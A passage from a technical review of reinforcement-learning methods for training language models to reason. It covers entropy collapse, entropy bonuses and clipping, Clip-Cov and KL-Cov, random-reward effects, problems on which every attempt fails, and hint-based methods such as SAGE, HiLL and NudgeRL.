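Here R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) equals 1, so accuracy cannot exceed b − a. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, for instance, the ceiling is 40%. Accuracy is 30% at an entropy of 0.69 and 39% at an entropy of 0.1, so by then only about one percentage point is left to gain.

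The curve fitted to the first 36 steps of training the Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about 1 percentage point. Its coefficients hardly depended on the algorithm and changed smoothly with model size.

The good fit is weaker evidence of a trade-off between entropy and accuracy than it seems. In an ordinary run, accuracy rises quickly, entropy falls quickly, and both then level off, so a curve with two adjustable parameters can link them whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues warn that the law may not be universal, since studies with other models or off-policy data found different patterns. They also attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

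### What happened when researchers controlled entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy by holding entropy near its starting value. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and strengthened an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below 0.37, its level before training. Accuracy kept rising and reached 34.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO, whose entropy fell to 0.018. This suggests that the model did not have to lose entropy to gain accuracy.

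Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy, on a scale from −1 to +1. The correlation was +0.42 on AIME 2024, close to zero on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The run that preserved entropy scored 6.3% on LiveCodeBench, about half of GRPO's 12.4%. Both models had trained on mathematics alone, so the LiveCodeBench results may reflect how well the training carried over to programming more than they reflect exploration. Still, the correlations show that higher entropy does not always mean a better model.

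The comparison by Yu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. GTPO, a GRPO variant with its own controls on entropy growth, brought entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GTPO still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, when it always chose the most likely token, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

GTPO did less well when models had repeated attempts at the same problems. Its pass@64 was 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% for the starting model. Entropy seems to be a better guide to pass@k than to ordinary accuracy, at least on problems like those in training. Jin and colleagues found that entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on all five of their mathematics sets, with correlations ranging from 0.13 to 0.59. Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of clipping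 limits and found that entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

Low entropy can also make a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right, a problem that accuracy scores do not show. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. Jin and colleagues found that an entropy bonus reduced this effect and an entropy penalty made it worse.

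### Entropy bonuses

The oldest remedy for entropy collapse is PPO's optional entropy bonus, which adds α × H to the objective, but α is hard to choose. Cui and colleagues tried four values. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus barely affected entropy, and at 0.01 entropy grew out of control. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but the model did no better than with the other methods they tried. A KL penalty against the starting model also steadied entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

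One reason for the sensitivity is that the bonus rewards any uncertainty, useful or not. Suppose a token has probability 0.99. If the remaining 1% goes to one sensible alternative, entropy is 0.056. If it is spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens, nearly all of them nonsense in that context, entropy is 0.17, so the bonus is about three times as large.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add an entropy term to the advantage instead. This method's effect on exploration is doubtful. When Jin and colleagues tried it, entropy fell slightly further than under plain GRPO, though average accuracy was marginally higher.

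A more successful approach adjusts the bonus during training. Jin and colleagues used a version that raises the coefficient by a fixed amount after each step with entropy below the target and lowers it after each step with entropy above the target. The bonus applies only while entropy is too low.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization*, developed this further after noticing that the best coefficient depends on the difficulty of the problems. When they trained Qwen3-4B on hard competition problems, a moderately larger bonus raised accuracy. On easy word problems it lowered accuracy, and a coefficient of 0.1 destabilized training on both. Their method, adaptive entropy regularization (AER), works in three steps:

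1. It sets the target entropy to a fixed fraction of the entropy at the first training step, since the starting value varies with the model, the data and the sampling temperature.
2. It gives each problem its own bonus, which is zero if the pass rate in the group is above a chosen threshold and grows as the pass rate falls below it. With a threshold of 50%, a problem with one pass in eight gets three quarters of the maximum.
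3. After each update it raises or lowers the maximum, depending on whether entropy is below or above the target.

On four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 51.1% with AER and 43.9% with plain GRPO, and its pass@32 was 72.5% with AER and 64.0% with GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model gained similar amounts. AER's average accuracy was at most one point higher than that of Clip-Cov, a rival method.

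### How the clipping limits affect entropy

With ε at 0.2, PPO and GRPO stop raising a rewarded token's probability once it is 1.2 times its value at sampling. Only tokens that started below 0.833 can reach this upper limit, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The limit therefore never affects the model's most confident choices, but it does restrict how much the probabilities of unlikely, rewarded tokens can grow. Raising those probabilities would increase entropy, so the limit lowers it.

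The lower limit, which stops updates from pushing a penalized token down further once it falls below 0.8 times its old probability, has the opposite effect. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. Lowering the unlikely token's logit by 0.3 reduces its probability to 0.0375, a ratio of 0.75, which is already below the limit. The same change to the likely token's logit reduces its probability only to 0.934, a ratio of 0.98, so the limit has no effect. The lower limit therefore mostly protects unlikely tokens from further suppression, which keeps entropy up.

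Park and colleagues proved a version of both results for positions where one token dominates. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and limits of 0.2, their theorem requires that token to have a probability of about 98.6%. Many but not all positions meet this requirement, and the proof also assumes that every context has its own independent logits. They therefore tested the effects directly on Qwen2.5-3B. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and applied the next update with neither limit, either one, or both. The lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015, so limits of equal width reduced entropy on balance in this test.

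When Jin and colleagues adopted DAPO's wider upper clipping limit of 0.28, entropy did not collapse and ended at 0.54, above its starting level. Widening the lower limit to 0.28 produced the lowest entropy of any clipping rule they tried, while narrowing it to 0.12 preserved some entropy. None of these changes improved average accuracy over ordinary GRPO.

Park and colleagues removed the upper limit entirely. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average pass@32 on four mathematics sets was 58.5%, compared with 53.5% with both limits. Average accuracy was practically unchanged, at 38.2% and 38.0%. Removing the lower limit reduced both measures. However, removing the upper limit can be dangerous in other settings, because it is meant to prevent sudden large updates.

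Causes other than clipping also contribute to entropy collapse. In Park and colleagues' runs with real rewards, entropy fell even without an upper clipping limit. Jin and colleagues made only one update per batch in one run, so clipping had no effect, but entropy still fell from about 0.37 to 0.12. With four updates per batch, it fell to 0.018, and pass@64 dropped from 74.4% to 71.3%, while average accuracy rose by less than one point. Less varied training data also lowered entropy, but a model trained on about 600 similar problems was about as accurate as one trained on all 17,000.

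### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues used the covariance formula to pick out the tokens that reduce entropy most. They gave every token in a batch the score

(log p − average log p) × (A − average A)

where A is the advantage and the averages are over the batch. The average score is the covariance itself. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. A few tokens thus have a disproportionate effect on entropy, and the two proposed methods treat only those:

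- **Clip-Cov** selects tokens at random from those with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update.
- **KL-Cov** takes the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion one, and penalizes any change from their probabilities at sampling.

Likely tokens that earned a reward can hardly reach the most extreme scores, although they are the usual explanation for a high score. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.4 and the average advantage is zero. In groups of eight, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, so a token that was almost certain scores at most 0.4 × 2.65 = 1.1. A token with a probability of 1% in a failed attempt, in a group where five of the eight attempts passed, scores (−4.6 + 0.4) × (−1.29) = 5.4. Under these assumptions, both methods work largely by keeping unlikely tokens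 in failed attempts from becoming even less likely, as the lower clipping limit does. Measurements by Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. Excluding GTPO, where many tokens had tied scores, and one run that broke down, the top 1% or so of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance in failed attempts and only 5% to 13% in successful ones.

In Cui and colleagues' own tests on seven sets of mathematics problems, both methods beat GRPO and the higher upper clip:

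| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with higher upper clip | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it stayed more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. A run with higher entropy and higher accuracy does not fit the original law, which describes only runs without entropy controls. Raising the upper clipping limit helped early on, but training later became unstable. Cui and colleagues found no relation between the entropy level they maintained and final accuracy, and they left open whether an ideal level exists.

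Other researchers got mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that Clip-Cov improved average accuracy by 6 points on Qwen3-4B and 9 on Qwen3-8B, while KL-Cov added only about 2 on each. Jin and colleagues found that neither method improved average accuracy, though both raised pass@64.

Clip-Cov also failed badly in the 7-billion-parameter run by Yu and colleagues, where accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every attempt then failed, so most groups gave GRPO nothing to learn from, and Clip-Cov had few tokens to act on. The study had only one run per method and model size, so it is unclear whether Clip-Cov caused the breakdown. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs,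 similarly reports that Clip-Cov brought an early gain before response length collapsed. It also describes other runs where low entropy accompanied useful learning, and recommends reading entropy alongside test results.

### Reweighting positive advantages

Jin and colleagues propose a simpler way to control entropy, based on the sign of the advantage. Likely tokens make up most of any attempt. When an attempt passes, and so has a positive advantage, training makes these tokens even more likely, which lowers entropy. When it fails, training shifts probability from them to the alternatives, which raises entropy. Some unlikely tokens in failed attempts lower entropy instead, and a few of them have very high covariance scores, but the likely tokens have a larger total effect.

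An experiment supports this account. Training only on tokens with positive or zero advantages lowered entropy to 0.015, the lowest value in the study, while training only on tokens with negative or zero advantages left it at 0.88, the highest. Both runs were less accurate than GRPO.

The proposed method multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. In the most successful version, the weight starts at 0, so the model at first learns only from its failures. The weight rises by 0.05 whenever entropy is above 0.2 and falls by 0.05 whenever it is below.

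Jin and colleagues tested this method against most of the others on the same model and data:

| Method | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper clip | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

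Average accuracy varied by only about 2 points across the methods, although final entropy varied by a factor of 30. Every method of controlling entropy raised pass@64, by between 2 and 4.5 points. These averages cover five sets of mathematics problems, three of which have at most 40 problems each, so the ranking of the methods means little. Even dropping the updates for a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages gave almost the same average accuracy as Clip-Cov.

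Work in 2026 has focused more on where in the model's output uncertainty is useful. EP-GRPO, one of the variants that Yu and colleagues tested, adjusts each token's advantage according to how uncertain the model was at that point. It kept the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@64 on MATH500 at its starting level of 94.8% and retained 96% of the variety in correct strategies, more than any other method they tested. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was slightly below GRPO's. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) addresses training with only a few examples. Jin and colleagues' results on small datasets suggest that collapse should be especially severe in this setting.

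### Why random rewards can raise scores

Two results from 2025 seem hard to reconcile with any account of exploration and exploitation. Qwen's mathematics models improved greatly on MATH500 when researchers rewarded their attempts at random, which leaves nothing to exploit. Scores also rose when researchers trained models only to lower their own entropy, without a verifier, even though this discourages exploration. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026, examines both results.

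Lowering entropy helps when a model's most probable answer is usually right. Suppose a problem has one correct and one wrong answer, and training sharpens the model by squaring both probabilities and rescaling them. If the correct answer's probability was 60%, it rises to 69%, and if it was 40%, it falls to 31%. When the correct answer is the more probable one on most problems, the model's average score rises even though it has learned nothing new, but it gets the other problems wrong more often.

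The effect of coin-flip rewards on entropy is harder to explain. The advantages are unrelated to the tokens, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy on average. But the formula leaves out clipping and the effects of larger steps. With the usual clipping limits, entropy fell in Chen and colleagues' runs. Park and colleagues saw the same in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, as they expected because the upper limit has the stronger effect. Without clipping, entropy rose. Chen and colleagues calculate that in a choice between two tokens, random updates tend to raise entropy if the more likely token has a probability above 82%, as it does at most positions in a language model's output.

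An earlier explanation for the gains from random rewards was that clipping favours answers that are already likely, including test answers that Qwen's models may have memorized. Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with and without clipping. Without clipping, entropy rose and MATH500 scores often improved, while scores sometimes fell with clipping. The gains therefore require neither clipping nor sharpening (concentrating probability on fewer answers). A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded at around step 150.

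Chen and colleagues also calculate that clipping's correction is at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped signal, and argue that clipping is therefore too weak to matter. This argument is less convincing than the experiment, because under random rewards the unclipped signal is noise that averages to zero, and a small but consistent bias can matter more in the long run than much larger noise.

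They conclude that random rewards can help, that the benefit depends on how strong the model is on the training problems, and that entropy does not determine performance. The evidence that strength matters is fairly good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on a moderately difficult set but not when trained on past AIME problems, whereas the stronger QwQ-32B did improve on the AIME set. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved less than the larger models.

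The reason for the gains is still unclear. Chen and colleagues model how much advantage correct attempts lose when a coin flip replaces the verifier. In a group of 16 attempts, the expected loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The smaller loss helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less. But in both cases the expected loss equals all the advantage a real verifier would have given, so correct attempts get no encouragement on average, and Chen and colleagues' model does not explain why scores go up.

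The experiments also do not rule out memorization. Chen and colleagues argue that memorization cannot explain the gains because the Llama model also improved, but they note that both its base model and its teacher show signs of having been trained on MATH500. Other researchers they cite found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm, and suspected flaws in how earlier studies had measured the gains. An improvement on MATH500 by one of Qwen's mathematics models is therefore weak evidence that a training method works, unless training with random rewards produces a smaller improvement.

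## Problems on which every attempt fails

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them, however varied they are. PPO can still discourage a failed attempt if its value model predicted some chance of success. If it predicted 10%, for example, the failed attempt gets a negative advantage. But as the value model learns that attempts at the problem always fail, its prediction approaches zero, and so does the advantage.

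### How often it happens

If each attempt passes with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | All 8 attempts fail | All 32 attempts fail | Attempts needed for an even chance of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 3% | 7 |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | about 690 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

The last two rows look alike during training but differ in principle. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* that all-fail groups are a problem of finite sampling. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the exact policy gradient still makes the rare correct answer more likely, but a group of eight samples almost never includes one. At a pass rate of exactly zero, more sampling cannot help because the model never produces a correct answer to reinforce.

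They also counted the training problems that three small models never solved. The training set had about 15,000 mathematics problems, including ones that were too easy or too hard. Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B never solved 40.2% of the problems during training, Qwen2.5-7B 10.3% and Qwen3-4B 1.3%. For the starting models, the unsolved shares were 56.9%, 29.8% and 21.8%. All-fail groups are therefore mainly a problem when the training set is too hard for the model, and hardly arise when a strong model trains on an ordinary set.

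These runs lasted 500 steps with 128 problems per step, so each problem came up about four times, and the Llama model made roughly 34 attempts at it. The model would fail all 34 attempts at a problem with a 1% pass rate about 71% of the time. Many of the 40.2% that went unsolved may therefore have been difficult for the model rather than impossible.

### The Matthew effect

The model gets updates from problems it sometimes solves and improves on them, but it gets none from problems it never solves. Noukhovitch (2026) calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line about giving more to those who already have. Noukhovitch grouped AIME questions by their initial difficulty in the Olmo 3.1 training run and found that most of those that started with no passes in 32 attempts stayed at zero.

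The effect also occurs when pass rates are low but not zero. In a group of eight, GRPO gives a lone success the largest advantage, +2.65, but the total upward push on a problem's correct answers is the number of passes times the advantage of each. This total is 2.65 with one pass, 3.46 with two and 4 with four. Averaged over all possible groups, including those that give no signal, a problem with a 50% pass rate gets about 18 times as much upward push as one with a 1% pass rate.

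*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) compared learning with the starting model's success rate on physics problems where a familiar formula stops being valid. Qwen3-8B learned all 10 of the physical mechanisms on which the starting model had succeeded in more than 10% of attempts, and 6 of the 32 on which the starting model had succeeded in fewer than 0.5%.

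Training can also lower accuracy on hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that training raised accuracy on the easier questions but lowered it on the most difficult ones, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that rewards rose mainly on problems that were already easy. A group in which every attempt fails does not counteract this, because it contributes nothing to the parameter updates while other problems do.

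Training only on the hardest problems can work poorly. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got the strongest and most stable improvements from easy and medium problems. Overly hard problems often gave a weak signal and led to degenerate behaviour such as repeating answers.

### Discarding groups and moving attempts around

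The most common response is to drop the uninformative groups. DAPO does this with dynamic sampling, which keeps a group only if it contains at least one pass and one fail, and samples more problems to replace the groups it drops. Each update then averages over a full batch of useful groups, without the zeros that the dropped groups would have added.

Developers still use this rule on large models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra was trained to write olympiad proofs, combines it with a filter applied beforehand, which kept only the 9,597 problems that the model solved in one, two or three of four attempts. *Neos* (2026), on a model that alternates between searching and reasoning about images, modifies the rule to allow up to 50% more attempts when all the attempts in a group have the same outcome. If the outcomes still agree, the problem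 is deferred to a later update. For a problem with a 1% pass rate, going from 8 attempts to 12 raises the chance of at least one pass from 8% to 11%.

Dynamic sampling makes better use of computation, but it does not help the model learn to solve the problems it drops. It shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty, which may strengthen the Matthew effect.

It also drops groups in which every attempt passed. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that this lets the model forget what it has mastered. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 16 attempts per problem, and all-pass groups grew to about a quarter of each batch. One update later, average accuracy on those problems was only about 95%. They attribute the drop to the lack of any gradient keeping the model's answers to those problems stable, and add a penalty for changing them. But some of the drop would have appeared without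 any update. A problem with a true pass rate of 95% gives 16 passes out of 16 about 44% of the time, and a second set of attempts would then usually score lower.

Another approach shifts attempts to hard problems from problems where extra attempts would add little. This recovers rare successes, but a problem with pass rate p needs an average of 1/p attempts to get its first pass. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that such methods make better use of existing signal but cannot create any when the pass rate is effectively zero.

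Making every group larger has given uneven results. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with plain GRPO. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 45.4% with 8 attempts per problem, 47.0% with 16, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. Training with groups of 64 used eight times as many tokens as training with groups of 8 and gave slightly lower accuracy. The runs were short, none using more than 88 million tokens, so the results may not apply to long training.

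The choice of problems also matters. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports notable gains in pass@k from concentrating training on problems that the model is unlikely to answer correctly. When the pass rate is zero, the training problems may have to change. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) mixed in easier versions of a task that their model could never solve, and this got training started.

### Penalizing every attempt in the group

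Changing the baseline lets GRPO produce an update from an all-fail group. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary passing attempt to the group. With eight fails and one imaginary pass, the mean reward is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so each real attempt gets an advantage of about −0.35. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the best pass@k overall when trained this way, ahead of training with PPO, GRPO and DAPO.

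This does create a signal, but it carries little information because it makes the eight failed attempts less likely without indicating what should replace them. The probability they lose goes to the model's other possible answers, which on a very hard problem are mostly wrong too.

### Hints

A hint changes the input instead of the scoring. If a problem is too hard as stated, the model may still solve it sometimes when given a plan, and the group then contains both passes and fails. The chance of a mixed group is

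1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

which is highest when the hinted pass rate is 50%. A hint that makes every attempt pass is as useless to GRPO as no hint at all.

Liao, Dong and colleagues' method, SAGE, has the model write its own hints. It needs a reference solution to each problem and works as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the plain problem. If any passes, training proceeds as usual.
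2. If all fail, the model reads the reference solution and writes a short plan that describes the procedure without carrying it out.
3. The model makes a new group of attempts with the plan added to the problem. If these all fail too, it writes a more detailed plan, up to a third level.
4. GRPO updates the model on the resulting group, with the plan still in the input.

SAGE gives the model hints during training but not when it is tested. It reduced the share of training problems on which every attempt failed from 40.2% to 30.0% for the Llama model, but only from 1.3% to 1.0% for Qwen3-4B. Writing new hints throughout training worked better than preparing them in advance, even when each problem had ten prepared hints.

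Xia and colleagues train a separate model to write hints for the solver, the model that attempts the problems. In their method, HiLL, the hint-writer starts from Qwen3-4B and receives the problem, a reference solution and one of the solver's failed attempts, so the hint can address the mistake the solver is currently making. The hint-writer proposes four hints, and the solver makes eight attempts with each valid one. The results provide the reward for training the hint-writer by GRPO.

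Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| One DeepSeek-R1 solution in each group (LUFFY) | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Hints from GPT-5.2 (Scaf-GRPO) | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| Self-written hints (SAGE) | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| Trained hint-writer (HiLL) | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Hints from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, did not improve on plain GRPO. Inserting complete solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 made the Llama model worse than it was before training. Liao, Dong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's hints revealed too much and that DeepSeek-R1's solutions differed too much from what the Llama model would write.

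The gains from the successful methods are real but modest for the extra computation they require. On the Qwen model, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO and HiLL about 2.6 times. On the weaker Llama model, which fails more often and so needs more hints, HiLL took 3.8 times as long. Plain GRPO ran without the same extra computation in these comparisons. A faster version of SAGE, which sets the hints' level of detail based on the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and scored 23.0% and 41.9%.

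### Carrying success over to the problem without the hint

An update made with the hint in the input directly raises the probability of the correct attempt given the problem and the hint, but not given the problem alone. SAGE and HiLL rely on shared parameters to carry the improvement over to the problem without the hint.

The direct alternative is to take an attempt written with a hint and train the model to produce it without one. Liao, Dong and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B on about 4,500 problems that had no passing attempt in an earlier run. Average test accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when the hint stayed in the input, probably because some tokens that follow naturally from the hint are very improbable without it, which makes the update large and erratic.

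Dropping the hint is not always harmful, though. In the physics study, the starting model was given the correct formula and wrote solutions using it. A warm-up stage then trained the model on those solutions, paired with the problems without the formula. Accuracy rose by 33 points, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 46. A formula may disturb the rest of the solution less than a multi-step plan does.

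Xia and colleagues try to predict which hints will carry over. They define hint reliance as the logarithm of how much more likely an attempt is with the hint than without it:

ρ = log π(attempt | problem and hint) − log π(attempt | problem)

Averaged over the correct attempts made with the hint, this equals log(p_hint / p) plus a KL divergence, where p_hint and p are the pass rates with and without the hint. The KL divergence is never negative, so

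p ≥ p_hint × e^(−ρ)

If half the hinted attempts pass and the average reliance is 2, the model must solve the problem without a hint at least 6.8% of the time. HiLL's reward for the hint-writer therefore multiplies the chance of a mixed group by a factor that shrinks as reliance grows.

The inequality is correct, but it describes the current model, not the effect of training. It also sets a minimum reliance for hints that work on the hardest problems. If the pass rate is 0.1% without the hint and 50% with it, reliance must be at least log 500, or 6.2. A hint that works can have low reliance only if the model could already solve the problem fairly often without it. If the pass rate without a hint is zero, every hint that works has infinite reliance.

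In practice, HiLL divides reliance by the length of the attempt, so the guarantee no longer applies. An attempt of 1,000 tokens with a reliance of 0.1 per token has a total reliance of 100, which makes the inequality useless, yet the reward falls by only 28%. Dividing by length may be preferable anyway, since the exact version would rule out help where models most need it. Experiments support the penalty better than the guarantee does. Accuracy was 24.6% for Llama and 44.2% for Qwen with the penalty, and 23.7% and 42.7% without it.

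The penalty also made the hints shorter and less mathematical. For a problem about the path traced by the intersection of two lines, the penalized hint-writer suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, while the unpenalized one defined the coordinates and set up the equations. For a problem about a trapezoid whose shorter diagonal has length 25, the penalized hint-writer told the model to expect "a result just above 25". HiLL is supposed to reject hints that leak the answer, but this one, which comes close to doing so, evidently got through. A verifier that checks only the final number would reward a model for guessing from it.

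Average accuracy makes it harder to judge whether hints let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On MATH500, the starting model already reached 96.4%, and neither GRPO nor hints improved on it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the starting model reached 67.2%, GRPO about 63%, training with self-written hints 69.7%, and training with a stronger model's hints 95.2%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score close to 100% in 1,024 attempts. A model that fails a question every time is repeating the same wrong options, so some of the gain to 95.2% may come from more varied answers rather than new knowledge.

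### Strategies and unfinished solutions

Hints of this sort require a reference solution, but Lee and colleagues' method, NudgeRL, does not. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, generates two strategies for each problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", and nobody checks whether they are useful. Each attempt has a 50% chance of getting one of the two strategies, picked at random, and otherwise gets none.

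The method can also give a larger advantage to a pass with a less reliable strategy. Suppose three of four attempts pass with strategy A and one of four passes with strategy B. Before rescaling, ordinary GRPO gives each pass an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. NudgeRL splits this into two parts, the attempt's reward minus its strategy's average and the strategy's average minus the group's, and can give the second part a smaller weight. At half weight, a pass with A gets 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, and a pass with B gets 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625.

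To carry the results over, NudgeRL combines the two kinds of update that Liao, Dong and colleagues compared, one that keeps the strategy in the input and one that leaves it out. Leaving it out caused no trouble here, possibly because a strategy's name changes the input far less than a plan does.

With 8 attempts per problem, NudgeRL averaged 48.9% accuracy, about the same as plain GRPO with 32 attempts and 3.5 points above GRPO with 8. It used a fifth of the tokens and about a third of the computation of the 32-attempt run. Strategies chosen at random worked better than those ranked best for each problem, so variety seems to matter more here than the quality of any single strategy. But if every strategy fails, all the advantages are still zero.

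Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, use a weaker model to get a stronger one to try solutions it would not usually write. The weaker model, Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.2-1B, writes a solution, and the researchers cut it off after the opening steps, at the point where the stronger model's uncertainty about the next step drops most sharply. The stronger model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, has to finish the partial solution in 20% of cases and gets only the problem in the rest. Fewer groups had identical outcomes, entropy stayed higher early in training, and the advantage over plain GRPO grew with the number of attempts allowed at test time.

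This is consistent with Zhou and Li's finding that, in Countdown, a trained model could often complete solutions it no longer began. But the average reward during training fell because some of the borrowed openings were misleading. Part of the new signal therefore probably came from easy problems that these openings had made harder, rather than from hard problems that had become solvable.

### How reliable is the label "unsolvable"?

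Most of these methods begin by deciding which problems are too hard, usually from a handful of attempts. If a model fails a problem 32 times in a row, its true pass rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. A filter based on four attempts, like the one used for Nemotron, discards a problem with a 10% pass rate as unsolved about two-thirds of the time.

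In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 competition problems, with groups of eight attempts per problem. An existing procedure for finding "unlearnable" problems flagged 218 because no attempt at them earned a reward during training. Given 128 new attempts at each, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

They also estimated how closely two separate evaluations of the same model would agree on which problems are hard, meaning those with a pass rate of at most 10%. Agreement, measured as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either, would be 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 attempts, 0.90 about 242 and 0.95 about 2,111. Most of the disagreement comes from problems close to the threshold, where one lucky pass changes whether a problem counts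 as hard.

Other evidence also suggests that few problems in the usual test sets are impossible for the starting model to solve, given enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token and got right after training. Before training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *MATH-BEYOND* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many starting models solve nearly every problem in MATH500 and AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts.

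A single correct answer in many attempts doesn't prove that a model can solve a problem either. In the physics study, some of the rare correct answers were right by coincidence. Most of the mechanisms that were hard for Qwen3-8B in that study were also hard for Ministral 3 8B, a model from another developer, so difficulty is not only an artefact of sampling.

Chakma and colleagues confirm that the so-called unlearnable problems improve more slowly. Their average reward rose by 0.04 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.11 for other difficult problems and 0.38 for easy ones. All-fail groups explain only part of this difference. The unlearnable problems averaged 2.1 usable groups per run, compared with 3.1 for other difficult problems and 5.3 for easy ones. But 22% of the unlearnable problems had at least as many usable groups as the average for other difficult problems and still improved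 slowly, so getting the first pass was not the main obstacle for them.

Noisy labels may harm training less than they harm research on training. Chakma and colleagues compared two versions of a difficulty filter, one that removed 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed 28%. The resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on held-out problems, although the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

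## What a penalty does to a failed attempt that was partly right

Suppose a model works through a problem in ten steps, makes one mistake, and gets the wrong answer. GRPO gives every token of a failed attempt the same negative advantage (−0.58 in the earlier example of a group of eight with two passes), so the update makes the nine correct steps less likely along with the mistake.

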